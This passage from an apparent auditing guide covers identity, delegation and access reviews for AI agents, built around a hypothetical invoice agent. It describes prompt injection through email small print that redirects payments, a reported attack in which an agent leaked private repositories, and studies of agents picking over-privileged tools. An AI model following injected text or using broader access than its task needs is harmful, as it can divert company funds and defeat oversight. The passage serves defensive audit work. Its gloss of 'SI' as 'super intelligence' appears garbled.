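Suppose the company also lets staff put questions to the invoice agent, and a clerk asks it why a supplier has not been paid. Most systems for delegating access build on OAuth 2.0, a standard that lets a person give an application limited access without handing over a password. The delegation might work as follows:

1. The clerk signs in and gives the agent its task.
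2. The agent asks the identity system for permission to look up orders and goods receipts on her behalf. A company policy or her own consent determines the answer.
3. The identity system issues a token, a short signed message that identifies the agent, the clerk, the permitted actions, the system it is meant for and the time it expires.
4. The agent sends the token to the accounting system along with its request.
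5. The accounting system checks the token and confirms that it covers the request. It should also check that the clerk may see the record herself.
6. The accounting system returns the record and logs both names.

With this token, the agent cannot change the supplier's bank details, even though its own account has permission to do so. Anyone who steals an ordinary token can use it, as with a key. NIST points to existing remedies, including short-lived tokens and a protocol that makes the sender prove it is the token's rightful holder.

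Much of this protection can disappear when one agent calls another. Suppose the company moves supplier records to a second agent, and the invoice agent passes the clerk's request on to it. If the invoice agent forwards its token, the second agent gets all the access that the clerk gave the first, and the log may still name only the invoice agent. If the second agent uses its own account, the clerk's name and the limits on her request are lost. The accounting system then checks only what the second agent may do, so the clerk could get a bank account changed even if she has no right to change it herself. Security researchers call this the confused deputy problem.

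To preserve the chain, the invoice agent would have to exchange its token for a narrower one that identifies the clerk and both agents. NIST mentions a specification, Transaction Tokens, meant to carry this information along the chain and reduce the authority at each step. Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026), in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, reviewed 89 sources on how agents get permission to act. They argue that a person should be able to trace each consequential action to whoever authorized it, limit it to what was delegated, and contest it afterwards. They found few documented deployments that reliably achieve all three from end to end.

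Surapani and colleagues also separate the path of authority from the path of information. For an auditor, this means that even a perfect chain of names may not explain an action. Suppose the invoice agent has changed a supplier's bank details. The log shows the service account, the list shows the agent and its owner, and the agent's record of that run shows the email that started it. The auditor still needs the text of the email and its attachment to discover that the instruction came from a line of small print. Nobody with authority over the account asked for the change. The audit file should record separately that the head of accounts payable is accountable for the change and that she didn't decide to make it.

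### What US government policy requires

Federal agencies have had to manage the identities of bots and AI since 2019 under memorandum M-19-17 from the White House budget office, *Enabling Mission Delivery through Improved Identity, Credential, and Access Management* (Vought, 2019). Each identity must be "distinguishable, auditable, and consistently managed", and agencies must be able to issue, update, revoke and destroy its credentials. The memorandum doesn't bind private companies, but its requirements are a reasonable minimum for them.

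GSA's playbook gives advice on meeting the requirement. It warns that digital workers are harder to tell apart from other software when they run on service, system or group accounts, although GSA's own bot policy lets several unattended bots share one. It also scores each digital worker on six factors to decide how much oversight it needs. The invoice agent would score:

- 10 for running unattended;
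- 5 for handling operational data;
- 10 for using both internal and external networks;
- 25 for affecting outside organizations;
- 10 for a standard system account;
- 10 for acting without human review.

The total is 70, which the playbook rates as high impact. If some suppliers are sole traders, their bank details may count as personal information, which scores 55 instead of 5 and would raise the total to 120, rated critical. Requiring a person to approve every action would lower the total by only five points. The scale gives much more weight to personal information than to unsupervised payments, so it is a poor guide to the risk of financial misstatement.

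Under the playbook, agencies need not give low-impact digital workers a separate identity, but they should reassess the impact after every code change. An AI agent may need reassessing more often, since an administrator can give it a new tool without changing any code.

NIST's work is at an earlier stage. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) proposed a project to demonstrate how existing identity standards could work for agents inside companies. The draft's questions included how to establish least privilege for an agent whose actions nobody can fully predict, and how to tie its actions back to a human authorization. *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026) reports that the draft drew more than 600 formal responses. NIST's cybersecurity center (NCCoE) has published a summary of the comments, but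 its project page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* (SI stands for "super intelligence"), still lists a project description as a future step. Auditors therefore have no finished NIST guide for testing agent identities and will have to use the company's own policy and general control frameworks such as COSO's.

### Owners, departures and retirement

COSO says an AI system's owner should have the authority to make necessary changes as well as accountability for the outcome. Someone who cannot suspend an agent or remove one of its tools lacks that authority, even if the list names them as its owner. GSA's playbook divides the role between a sponsor and a custodian. The sponsor, who must be a federal employee, is accountable for compliance and oversees who has access to the digital worker. The custodian, who may be a contractor, runs it day to day and changes its passwords.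 At the invoice company, the head of accounts payable would be the sponsor and the systems administrator would be the custodian.

The playbook recommends that the custodian have access comparable to the digital worker's. For the invoice agent, this would let one administrator both edit bank details and propose payments. The company should probably not follow this recommendation, because the administrator can maintain the agent without being able to do its job.

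Sponsors and custodians reconfirm their responsibility once a year, or every six months for critical digital workers. The playbook also provides for a backup custodian, but none of its steps covers a sponsor who leaves. If the head of accounts payable confirmed her role in January and resigned in February, her agent could run for eleven months with nobody responsible for it. It would be better to check the agents' owners each time someone leaves or changes jobs, using the list of leavers that the human resources department already sends to IT. A successor should accept each agent in writing, and the company should suspend any agent that has no owner by a set date. It should also replace any keys or passwords the leaver could have copied.

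An agent that runs on an employee's own login becomes a problem when that employee leaves. Closing the login stops the agent, so a department that depends on the agent has a reason to ask IT to keep the account open. An auditor can look for such accounts by searching the logs for activity under the names of people who have left.

Retiring an agent takes more than switching it off, as GSA found with its bots. For the invoice agent, the company would:

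1. stop new emails from starting it, and hand unfinished invoices to a clerk;
2. revoke its tokens and API keys, and disable the service account;
3. remove the access that staff received to build, test or maintain it;
4. remove it from the tools that any other agent can call;
5. keep its logs, instructions and model version for as long as an auditor may need them;
6. enter the retirement date on the list.

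Booth and colleagues are considering a standard called SCIM, which can create, update and remove identities across several systems automatically. It would help disable accounts, but only in connected systems, and it would not find a key that a developer had pasted into a configuration file. The auditor can check whether a retired agent's accounts or keys are still in use by searching the logs of every system the agent used, and the model provider's usage records, for activity after the retirement date.

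## Reviewing what an agent is able to do

Once the auditor knows which agents exist and which accounts they use, the next step is to find out what those accounts can do. Auditors do this for people and ordinary programs with a privileged access review. Privileged access lets an account change systems, permissions or important records in ways that ordinary users can't. The same review is a sensible start for an agent, but an agent can pass it and still be able to send the company's money to a thief.

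### A standard privileged access review

The review applies the principle of least privilege, which Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder set out in 1975. Companies rarely achieve it. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) cites a vendor's analysis in which cloud accounts used only 1% of their permissions, and a study of 447,000 automated workflows on GitHub, 99.8% of which had more access than they needed.

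A typical review has seven steps:

1. **Extract the accounts and roles.** The auditor takes them directly from the system, because a list that somebody has prepared may leave some out.
2. **Identify the powerful ones.** Role names can mislead, so the auditor looks for the permissions underneath, such as the right to create users or alter records directly in the database.
3. **Compare them with the job.** The holder's manager explains why the work needs each powerful permission.
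4. **Check the approvals.** Someone with authority should have approved the access before it began, and the system should show what that person approved and no more.
5. **Check the password vault.** This software stores the passwords of powerful accounts, releases them to named people and records each release. The auditor looks for powerful accounts that are missing from it.
6. **Check the emergency accounts.** These bypass the usual limits when normal access fails. Each use should match a real incident, and somebody should have reviewed it afterwards.
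7. **Check time-limited access.** Some companies grant administrator rights for a few hours at a time. The auditor confirms that the rights really expired.

The invoice agent could do well in this review. It has one service account with one role, the head of accounts payable approved it, and the password is in the vault. At the third step, a careful reviewer would question the agent's right to edit bank details, but might accept it because the clerks who used to do the work had it too. The evidence would not show that anyone who can email the invoice mailbox may be able to direct the account.

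### The confused deputy

This confused deputy problem, which can also arise when one agent passes a request to another, is much older than AI agents. In *The Confused Deputy*, Hardy (1988) tells a "nearly true" story about Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Its customers could run a compiler, which translates code into a form the computer can execute, and name a file to receive debugging output.

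The compiler also collected statistics on how people used the programming language. It stored them in a system directory, so it had permission to write to files there. According to a summary by EPFL, a Swiss university, the same directory held the billing records. One customer named the billing file as the destination for the debugging output, and the compiler overwrote the billing records.

The operating system checked only whether the compiler had permission to write to the billing file, which it did. It never checked the rights of the customer, who had no such permission. University of Texas slides, also titled *The Confused Deputy*, point out that the compiler had two sources of authority, one of which was the user. It had no way to specify to the system which authority it was using for which file.

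Hardy concluded that computers needed capabilities, references that both identify a file and grant the right to use it. With capabilities, the customer would have had to hand over one for the debugging file and would have had none for the billing file.

For the invoice agent, the supplier corresponds to the customer and the bank details to the billing file. Surapani and colleagues treat prompt injection as a variant of the confused deputy, in which an agent acts on untrusted text with the authority of the person it works for. An agent is harder to protect than the compiler was, because the customer could misdirect the compiler through only one field, which a programmer could have checked, while an agent can take direction from any text it reads. For the invoice agent, that includes emails and their attachments, comments on purchase orders and notes that warehouse staff type on goods receipts.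 The auditor should list who can write each of these, because they may all have some influence over the agent's account.

### What a list of roles leaves out

Surapani and colleagues argue that a system should consider the operation, its target, its arguments and the delegated authority when deciding whether to allow each tool call. Arguments are the details the agent fills in when it calls a tool, such as a supplier number and a new value. A role called "edit supplier records" looks the same in a report whether the agent can only correct a phone number or can also replace a bank account. The auditor can check by calling the tool in a test system with a new bank account as the argument. If the tool rejects the change but the agent's user account has permission to make it, only the tool's code prevents the change, and anyone with that user account's password could bypass the tool.

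A credential can also give an agent much more access than its task requires. Parkinson and colleagues describe a coding assistant that logs in to GitHub with an older type of access token. Summarizing the open issues in one project takes two read-only tools, but the token gives the assistant about 40, 16 of which can change things, in every project its user can access. In a reported attack, an instruction in a public project led an agent to read its user's private projects and publish them.

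Read access can do harm when an agent can also send messages. An invoice agent that can look up orders and send email could disclose one supplier's prices to another, even though permission to look up orders seems harmless by itself.

In 2026, agents reached systems nobody had meant them to reach, so the review has to cover the systems an agent can reach as well as the roles it holds. With the company's permission, the auditor can try to connect from the machine that runs the agent to systems not on the agent's list, and search that machine for stored passwords and keys.

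### The invoice agent, tool by tool

For each tool, the auditor should find out the worst thing the agent could do with it, whether the company could undo the damage, and the least access the agent needs to do its job.

| Tool | Worst action available | Can the company undo it? | Narrowest grant that still does the job |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the invoice mailbox | Take in confidential messages, or instructions from a stranger | No, the agent has already read them | Read-only, in this mailbox, for messages from suppliers' registered addresses; a clerk sees the rest |
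| Look up orders and receipts | Collect every supplier's prices and terms | Nothing changes, but the agent may pass the information on | Read-only, for the supplier whose invoice it is handling |
| Edit supplier records | Replace bank details with a thief's | The record, yes; payments already made, often not | None; the agent sends proposed changes to a clerk |
| Post invoices | Record false or duplicate invoices | Yes, with a reversing entry, if somebody notices | Only against an open order and goods receipt, up to the amount outstanding |
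| Propose payments | Send many false payments, each below $10,000 | Only until the bank sends the money, unless the recipient's bank helps | Only for a posted invoice, once, to the bank account on file, within a daily total |
| Email suppliers | Disclose confidential data, or agree to a false claim | No | Replies to registered addresses, from approved templates |

The clearest finding is that the agent does not need to edit supplier records. Processing an invoice requires correct supplier details, but a clerk can make any corrections. If the company removes both the editing tool and the account's permission to edit, the agent loses its most direct way of diverting payments. Some invoices will then have to wait for a clerk to update the supplier's details.

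The company should set the other limits in the accounting and email systems. If it only writes them into the agent's instructions, they depend on the model following those instructions every time.

The $10,000 limit is also weaker than it looks because it applies only to individual payments. The agent could propose ten payments of $9,900 and send $99,000 without the treasurer seeing any of them. At its normal volume of 4,000 invoices a month, the permissions alone would allow up to $40 million a month. Surapani and colleagues identify the lack of limits on the combined effect of many permitted actions as one of the main unresolved gaps in controlling agents. For payments, though, a daily limit on the total is a familiar control, and the company could set it slightly above what it normally pays in a day.

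### Role-based, task-based and time-limited grants

A company can attach permissions to a role, to a single task or to a period of time. Most companies use roles for their staff, because changing an employee's permissions for every task would take too much work.

| | Role-based | Task-based | Time-limited |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the agent gets | Everything the job might need | What the current task needs | Extra permissions that expire |
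| Example for the invoice agent | Post invoices for any supplier | Post this invoice against this order | Post invoices for the next hour |
| Main weakness | Permissions remain when no task needs them | The company may misjudge what the task needs | The agent can do a lot before they expire |

Role-based grants work better for agents with a fixed set of tasks than for general-purpose agents. Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues (2025), in *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing*, compare agents with phone apps. An app does a fixed set of things, so its developer can list the permissions it needs and a reviewer can check them against the code. The permissions a general-purpose agent needs become clear only when somebody gives it a task. To comment on one issue in a software project, for example, the agent needs to open that issue and write in its comment box. The next task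 may require different permissions.

The invoice agent is more like an app in this respect. It does the same job for every invoice, so a carefully written role would remove most of its excess access. Task-based grants would usefully limit it further, to one supplier and one order at a time. These grants matter more for a general assistant, whose role would have to cover everything staff might ask it to do.

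Time limits on access suit people better than agents. An administrator can make only a limited number of changes in four hours of extra access, but an agent could change hundreds of supplier records in a few minutes. An expiry time still limits how long a stolen credential is useful. For an agent, it works best if the permissions also end when the task does.

Parkinson and colleagues propose combining these approaches. An agent would start with a small set of permissions and could borrow more, within limits set by its owner, at a cost deducted from a budget. The cost rises as the agent approaches a forbidden combination. In their main example, which follows a rule published by Meta, an agent may not combine untrusted input, sensitive data and a way to send data out or change things. If φ is the share of these three properties already present, the cost multiplier is 1/(1 − φ). The multiplier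 is 1.5 with one property and 3 with two, and the system refuses the third. A property counts as present until the agent's working memory is cleared, because sensitive data may remain there after the agent loses access to it.

The invoice agent has all three properties: it reads strangers' emails, sees suppliers' bank details and can send emails and post invoices. The proposed system would therefore prevent one agent from doing the whole job in a single session. That result is useful to an auditor, but the company would have to redesign the process or accept the risk. The proposal is untested and leaves open how well it would work in practice.

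### A test of task-based permissions

Noyan (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents*, measured how much task-based grants improve on role-based ones. In his system, an agent receives a permission only if it passes three checks:

- the department's role must allow it;
- a classifier, a small model that reads the task description, must predict that the task needs it;
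- it must not complete a combination that company policy forbids.

The test used 600 invented tasks at a fictional company with six departments. Each task had a label listing the minimum permissions it needed from a set of 15. Noyan trained the classifier on 500 tasks and tested it on the other 100. He gave each permission a weight of 3, 2 or 1 according to its risk, so an agent with all 15 had an exposure of 31 points.

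Role limits alone removed 27.9% of that exposure, the classifier alone removed 84.2%, and the two together removed 84.4%. Adding the policy rules removed no more. Few companies would deliberately give an agent all 15 permissions, so role limits are a fairer baseline for the classifier, which removed 78.3% of the exposure they left.

These percentages count every permission removed, including those the task needed. With the role limits and the classifier together, 23% of tasks lost at least one permission they required. Before the experiment, Noyan decided that a usable system should withhold a needed permission on fewer than 10% of tasks and that at least 90% of its grants should be correct, averaged across permission types. No setting he tried met both conditions. Claude Haiku 4.5, a commercial model he tested as an alternative classifier, withheld a needed permission on 11% of tasks, compared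 with 21% for the small model at the same setting. But it also granted an unnecessary one on 42% of tasks, compared with 23% for the small model.

Some errors arose because the permissions themselves were too broad. The permission to read databases accounted for 34% of the remaining weighted excess because it covered both harmless and sensitive data, which even a better classifier could not separate. The permission to edit supplier records has the same defect if it covers both phone numbers and bank accounts.

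Noyan also tested the policy rules without the classifier, as if an attacker had bypassed it. In three departments, the rules removed between 11.5% and 13.6% of the weighted permissions and blocked between 6% and 31% of legitimate tasks. They removed nothing in the other three. Of the 57 blocked tasks, 56 would never have used both permissions in a forbidden pair. Noyan concludes that such rules should apply when an agent tries to use the second permission in a pair rather than before the agent starts, but he did not test this.

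The experiment is good evidence that roles give agents far more access than most tasks need. It provides little evidence about resistance to attack, because every task was legitimate. The classifier was also trained and tested on the same six departments, so it might perform worse elsewhere.

Noyan acknowledges that the classifier would grant too much if an attacker tampered with the task description. That is a serious problem for the invoice agent, whose task arrives as an email from outside the company. A fixed rule that limits each run to the supplier registered under the sender's address and that supplier's open orders would be safer. If 23% of invoices lacked a needed permission, 920 a month would go to a clerk. The real figure would probably be lower, because invoices resemble one another more than the tasks in the test did.

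### Whether agents choose the weaker tool

An agent may have two tools that can do the same job, one with much broader powers than the other. Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026), in *When Lower Privileges Suffice*, tested which tool agents use. They built 544 simulated scenarios, each with a task and six tools that could each complete it. Three of the tools had ordinary permissions and three had broader ones. In one scenario, the agent had to record an employee's new manager. It could use the personnel system, or write directly to the database and bypass the usual checks.

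The ordinary tools sometimes returned temporary errors, as real systems do. A choice counted as over-privileged if the agent used a broader tool before trying all three ordinary ones. Six of the 11 models did this in more than 30% of scenarios. The rate was 64.9% for Qwen3-8B, a small model, and below 10% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5.

Most of these choices were reactions to errors. GPT-5.2 chose a broader tool immediately in five scenarios, in 13 after one ordinary tool had failed, and in 35 after two had failed.

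Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues (2026), in *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?*, ran the same scenarios on eight models. Several of their rates were close to those in the first study, but Llama-3.1-8B's was 12.9% rather than 55.9%. The researchers ordered the tools and ran the models differently from the first study, so an auditor should not treat a published rate as a fixed property of a model.

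The rerun also showed that the original measure misses many cases. It stops counting after an agent has tried each ordinary tool once, even though a second attempt would have succeeded. On that measure, Kimi K2.5 made an over-privileged choice in 18.0% of scenarios, but it used a broader tool at some point in 87.3% of them.

Instructions and labels make agents less likely to use broader tools than they need, but don't reliably prevent it. Parkinson and colleagues labelled each tool with how much power it had, which often only delayed the use of broader tools. Adding an instruction to prefer the least powerful tool worked better. With both the labels and the instruction, Qwen3.5-397B completed 51.1% of scenarios without a broader tool, up from 18.8%. Yang and colleagues found that training a model to refuse harmful requests did not reliably help, but training it to prefer weaker tools cut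 Qwen3-8B's rate of using stronger ones to 27.0%.

These scenarios were all simulated, with tools designed to be interchangeable. Real tools often overlap only in part, so the rates may not apply to them. Even so, leaving an agent with a broader tool it doesn't need is hard to justify. The auditor can look for such tools, then make the ordinary ones fail in a test system and observe what the agent does next. The invoice agent has no exact duplicates among its tools, but it could edit a supplier record as a shortcut. If an invoice shows a different bank account from the one on file, the agent might change the record instead of asking a clerk.

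Stopping can be the right response, since an invoice that waits for a clerk costs the company much less than a payment to the wrong account. In the rerun, Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed only 19.9% of scenarios when given no added instructions or labels, mostly because it tried each ordinary tool once and then reported the failure.

### Permissions that combine across agents

In *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI*, Parisel (2026) argues that least privilege is not enough even when every agent's permissions are narrow, because one agent may be able to write something that another reads, or approve access that another uses. He proposes "least autonomy", which also accounts for what an agent could do through other agents it can influence.

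Suppose again that a second agent edits the supplier records, this time taking its requests from a shared queue. The invoice agent can no longer change bank details, but it can add requests to the queue. A reviewer who checks each agent's permissions separately might approve both. If small print in an invoice leads the first agent to request a change of bank details and the second agent makes it, the payment still goes to the thief.

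Parisel's method represents such influence as a diagram. It can draw an arrow from one agent to another if the first can write where the second reads, or if the two can communicate directly. An agent's effective autonomy is everything it can do itself, plus everything that agents further along the arrows can do. A system passes if:

- no agent's effective autonomy spans too much of the organization;
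- the company has authorized every arrow;
- no connected agents can combine approval with access, or bring together areas the company wants to keep apart.

The method leaves out arrows whose potential impact falls below a threshold. To measure impact, Parisel uses the distance between two resources in the company's structure:

*d* = *F* × 2<sup>−(2*D* + 1)</sup>

*D* is the depth of the smallest unit that contains both resources, counting the whole company as 0. *F* ranges from 1 to 2 depending on how sensitive the resources are. An arrow's impact is the largest distance between the resources that count for the two agents. In Parisel's worked example, Finance is at depth 2 and the threshold is 0.21875, the distance between certain sensitive resources in Finance and Engineering.

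The invoice company shows a weakness in this measure. If everything both agents use is inside Finance, no distance can exceed 2 × 1/32, or 0.0625. That is well below the threshold, so the diagram would have no arrow between the agents, even though together they can divert a payment. Payment fraud often requires access to only one department, and distance across the organization is a poor guide to its cost. Parisel lets each company choose its own threshold and leaves close connections to ordinary access controls. A threshold of zero would include the missing arrow and every other connection, and somebody would have to authorize them all.

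Parisel is right that reviewing permissions one at a time can miss what agents can do together. The fault lies more in how reviewers apply least privilege than in the principle itself, since they could count what an agent can cause others to do as part of its access. Reviews of employees' access ignore this kind of influence too, but a second clerk will usually question a strange request, while a second agent may not.

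Parisel illustrates his theory with an invented company and does not test it on a real one. An auditor can apply the main idea without the formula by listing where each agent writes, which other agents read from those places, and what those agents could then do. At the invoice company, this would identify the queue as the problem. The company would fix it by making the second agent's tool reject any change of bank details that a clerk has not confirmed with the supplier.

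## Repeating the access review on a schedule

A privileged access review shows what an account can do on one date, but permissions change afterwards. Suppose the invoice company removes the agent's permission to edit supplier records. A few months later, an administrator restores it to clear a backlog of address changes and forgets to remove it again. Companies try to catch such cases through access recertification, a periodic review in which a responsible person confirms or removes each entitlement, meaning each specific permission an account holds. Groll (2025) describes these reviews as the de facto standard for finding excessive permissions by hand.

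### The six steps

Suppose the company's accounting system holds 2,000 entitlements, including the agent's. A review would go as follows:

1. **Freeze the list.** An administrator exports every account and its entitlements on a set date, so that everyone reviews the same list.
2. **Prove it complete.** Someone compares the export with the system's own totals and checks which filters the administrator used. A filter that selects only employees would leave out the invoice agent.
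3. **Route each entitlement to someone who knows the work.** For a clerk, this is usually her manager. For the agent, the head of accounts payable can judge whether it needs to post invoices, but the owner of the supplier database is better placed to judge whether it should edit records.
4. **Record the decision.** The record shows who decided, when, and whether to keep or remove the entitlement. Powerful entitlements also need a reason.
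5. **Remove what the reviewer refused.** An administrator makes the change in the system.
6. **Confirm the removal.** Someone exports the list again and checks that the refused entitlements have gone. A closed ticket shows only that an administrator reported doing the work.

Open Measure's *Line Manager Recertifications*, a page in a community wiki on identity management, adds that the company should tell reviewers about risks and unusual entitlements, follow up with those who don't respond, and archive every decision.

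The steps also need a deadline because the exported list goes out of date. GitLab, a software company, aims in its *Access Review Procedure* to complete everything within a month of the export. If any part of a quarterly review is unfinished when the quarter ends, GitLab says the review would likely count as ineffective for compliance purposes.

### How auditors test the review

The auditor first repeats the export, or watches an administrator do it, then compares the result with the list the reviewers received. The auditor can also use the list of agents to check that every agent with an account in the system appears in the review. Another check is whether each scheduled review took place, since GSA did not carry out its annual bot reviews.

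An auditor can find late removals fairly easily by comparing the date each entitlement was refused with the date the system log shows the permission ending. If an account held a wrong permission for some time, the auditor then checks what the account did with it, which GitLab calls a lookback review. For the invoice agent, this would mean searching the log for every supplier record the agent edited after the administrator restored the permission.

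The auditor finds reviewers who approved their own access by matching each reviewer's name to the account holder's. This test doesn't work for an agent, because its account has no human holder. The head of accounts payable owns the invoice agent and her department depends on it, so she has an interest in keeping its access broad, much as she would with her own. The financial controller or the owner of the supplier database would be a more independent reviewer for any permission that can redirect money.

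Approval without checking is the hardest failure to detect, because it leaves the same record as a careful approval. The auditor can ask a reviewer to explain a few decisions, and can look for access approved for people who had already left or for hundreds of approvals within a few minutes. The company could also add some entitlements it knows are wrong to the review list and count how many the reviewers reject.

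### How reviewers behave

Reviewers seem to approve far too many permissions. Baumer, Reittinger and colleagues (2024), in *Digital Nudges for Access Reviews*, asked ten specialists what share of permissions in medium and large organizations is excessive, and the average answer was 22.8%. They also cite a real case from Groll, Kern and colleagues (2021), in *Monitoring Access Reviews by Crowd Labelling*, in which reviewers removed only 1.2% of the permissions they reviewed. The first figure is an estimate and the two figures cover different organizations, but the gap between them is very large.

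One possible cause is that access reviews are hard. Jaferian, Rashtian and Beznosov (2014), in *To Authorize or Not Authorize*, interviewed people about access reviews and found five main difficulties: the number of permissions, their technical complexity, how often reviews happen, human error, and exceptional cases. They concluded that a reviewer needs to know about the users, their jobs, their access rights and how the access policy has changed.

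They then designed a new review screen, AuthzMap, and compared it with two commercial systems in a study with 340 participants. (Jaferian's thesis, *User-centered design of identity and access management systems*, gives the number as 430.) AuthzMap made reviewers more efficient in five of seven tasks, more accurate in one and less accurate in another. A better screen can therefore save a lot of time without making decisions much more accurate.

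Baumer and colleagues tested reviewers' decisions more directly by having 102 students in Germany, most of them studying business informatics or IT security, play the head of a marketing department. Each student received a one-page description of what the department's teams did and reviewed 160 permissions, half of which were unnecessary. The description gave enough information to decide every case correctly. One group saw no preselected answer, a second saw "approve" already selected, and a third saw "remove" already selected.

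On average, 21.6% of the permissions the students kept were excessive. The students left about 19 of the 80 unnecessary permissions in place and wrongly removed about nine of the 80 necessary ones. Preselecting "remove" raised the average number of removals from 68, with nothing preselected, to 77. But some of the extra removals were mistakes, and overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups.

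The students took 22 minutes on average, or about eight seconds per decision. Those who spent longer were not generally more accurate. But the six who finished in six minutes or less left the permissions worse than before the review, on the study's overall measure of accuracy. Two students accepted the preselected answer all 160 times. An auditor can use decision times to choose which reviews to examine more closely, though a fast review isn't necessarily a bad one.

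The experiment has clear limits, since the participants were students in an invented company and two of the researchers work for the maker of the review software. It probably also understates the problem, because the students had no reason to fear the consequences of removing access. In a real company, a manager who removes access a colleague needs will hear about it quickly and take the blame. If she approves unnecessary access, probably nobody will notice, and she shares the responsibility with everyone who approved it before her.

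Simple fixes, such as requiring reviewers to write a note for each permission, may not help much. At one company that did this, a reviewer typed question marks into every box. Asking reviewers to rate their own performance might work better, since the students' self-ratings correlated fairly closely with their accuracy (0.61). But managers may be less frank if they know an auditor will read their answers.

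A reviewer may find it easier to remove a permission from an agent than from a colleague, who might take offense. But a mistaken removal could stop 4,000 invoices a month, and the head of accounts payable might approve every permission to avoid that.

Groll describes a method that uses reviewers' refusals to find similar permissions elsewhere and recommend their removal. If the supplier database's owner refuses the invoice agent's editing permission, for example, the company could check which other agents can edit the database.

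### The cost of a quarterly review and the gap it leaves

At 30 seconds each, reviewing 2,000 entitlements takes about 17 hours, and four reviews a year take about 67. At the students' pace, one review would take less than five hours, so a busy manager can save a lot of time by hurrying. According to Baumer and colleagues, large organizations have at least 100,000 permissions to review. At 30 seconds each, that would take more than 800 hours, and some organizations may not finish one review before the next begins.

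Even with careful quarterly reviews, a wrong permission granted at a random moment in a 90-day quarter stays in place for about 45 days on average before the next review. In that time, the invoice agent handles about 6,000 invoices, compared with 600 for a clerk with a tenth of its volume.

Most of the 6,000 invoices would be unaffected, but any of them could contain a line of small print that makes the agent use the permission. To bring the agent's average down to the clerk's 600 invoices, the company would have to review its access every nine days.

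The 45-day average also depends on the reviewer noticing the wrong permission and an administrator removing it the same day. If the process takes the month that GitLab allows, the average rises to about 75 days and 10,000 invoices. If the reviewer misses the wrong permission, the agent handles another 12,000 invoices before the next review.

### What the reviewer of an agent needs to see

A manager reviewing a clerk's access can rely on what she already knows about the clerk's job. She doesn't need a document telling her what the clerk does all day or who gives her instructions. With an agent, the reviewer can't assume any of this, and the name of an entitlement gives little help. The review should therefore include four more things:

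| What to show | What the reviewer can decide from it | For the invoice agent |
|---|---|---|
| Tools | Which actions the agent can take, and within what limits | Whether the editing tool accepts a new bank account or only a new address |
| Connected data | What the agent can read, and who can put text there | Anyone who knows the mailbox address can send it an email |
| Instructions | Whether the agent's task still matches its access | The current instructions, with every change since the last review marked |
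| Recent use | Which permissions the agent used, and how often | The number of calls to each tool, and a list of every change to bank details |

Recent use is probably the most helpful, because it gives the reviewer something specific to check. If the agent changed bank details three times in the quarter, she can look at all three cases. If it never did, the permission is a good candidate for removal. A clerk may need an unused permission to cover for a colleague on leave, but the company can usually restore an agent's permission when it is needed.

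Groll points out that access logs show which permissions people need, but the logs are less reliable for an agent, which may use a permission simply because it has it. If the log shows that the invoice agent corrected 200 supplier addresses, a reviewer might conclude that it needs permission to edit them, even though a clerk should have made those corrections.

Thirty seconds per entitlement is too short for this kind of review. At that rate, reviewing the invoice agent's six tools would take three minutes. Reading its instructions, checking who can write to its data sources and looking at its riskiest actions might take an hour, or four hours a year if the review is quarterly. That is little compared with the 67 hours for the whole system.

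Reviews of employees' access have to change too, because of the confused deputy problem. Purrington's *The ghost in the machine*, a blog post from the identity software company SailPoint, describes a marketing analyst whose own account would pass a normal review, but who can use an agent that adjusts budgets in the company's finance system. Reviewers should therefore also see which agents each employee can direct and what those agents can do for that employee. Purrington claims that almost nobody periodically reviews the access of nonhuman accounts, but gives no figures, and SailPoint sells software for managing such accounts.

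Some products now include agents in their access reviews. Cakewalk's product page *Access Reviews* describes a single view of people, applications and agents, with details such as the reason for access and the date of last activity. That date can reveal an abandoned agent, but for the invoice agent it would nearly always be the day of the review, so it can't replace a count of how often the agent used each tool.

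### Calendar, events or expiry

A company can review access on fixed dates, review it when something changes, or let permissions expire unless someone renews them. The workload estimates below assume that reviewing an agent takes an hour and that the invoice agent changes about once a month.

| | Calendar review | Event-based review | Expiry by default |
|---|---|---|---|
| When someone decides | Every quarter | After a new tool, data source, model or owner | Before the permission's end date |
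| How long a wrong permission lasts | About 45 days on average | Until someone reviews the change; about 130 invoices for each day's delay | Until the end date, unless someone renews it |
| Main cost | 67 hours a year for 2,000 entitlements | 12 hours a year for the agent, plus the work of setting up alerts | Time spent on renewals, and stopped work when someone forgets one |
| Main weakness | Reviewers spend most of their time on access that has not changed | Nobody reviews a change that did not trigger an alert | Renewal can become automatic |

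Event-based reviews suit agents well because the events that matter are fairly easy to define. A new tool adds actions. A new data source may let more people influence the agent. A new model may use the same permissions differently, which makes the record of recent use less informative. A new owner should look at the agent's access before agreeing to answer for it. Open Measure already recommends a similar extra review when an employee changes jobs. It is harder to make sure the reviewer hears about every change. The administrator who restored the invoice agent's editing permission, for instance, may not have thought of it as a new tool. An automatic alert from the accounting system whenever an agent's permissions change would be more reliable than asking administrators to report changes.

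Expiry is better for temporary access. *Identity Governance regulates access control in Azure AD*, an ADMIN Magazine article on Microsoft's identity service, advises that giving access without a time limit or a review normally makes no sense. If the administrator had restored the editing permission for two days, forgetting about it would have done much less harm, because the agent would have handled about 270 invoices with the permission rather than 6,000.

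But expiry is disruptive for permissions the agent needs every day. If nobody renewed its permission to post invoices, about 130 invoices a day would pile up, and the company would need ten clerks to keep up with them. The company could send warnings before permissions expire, but a manager who receives one every month may start renewing without reviewing the permission.

The invoice company would probably do best to combine all three. It could let temporary and unusually powerful permissions expire, review the agent after each relevant change, and keep the quarterly review for everything else. For the agent, the event-based and quarterly reviews together would take about 16 hours a year. If the quarterly review found a new tool or permission that nobody had reviewed when it was added, the company would know that an alert had failed and could look for other missed changes.

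## Finding duties that one agent should not combine

A reviewer can have a good reason to approve each of an account's entitlements, yet the combination may let the account's user steal money and hide the theft. Auditors look for such combinations when they test segregation of duties, the practice of dividing a sensitive process so that no one party can both commit and conceal an error or fraud. Companies adopted this practice for people, who might be tempted to steal. An AI agent has no use for the money, so the benefit of separating its duties is less obvious.

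### Why companies divide duties

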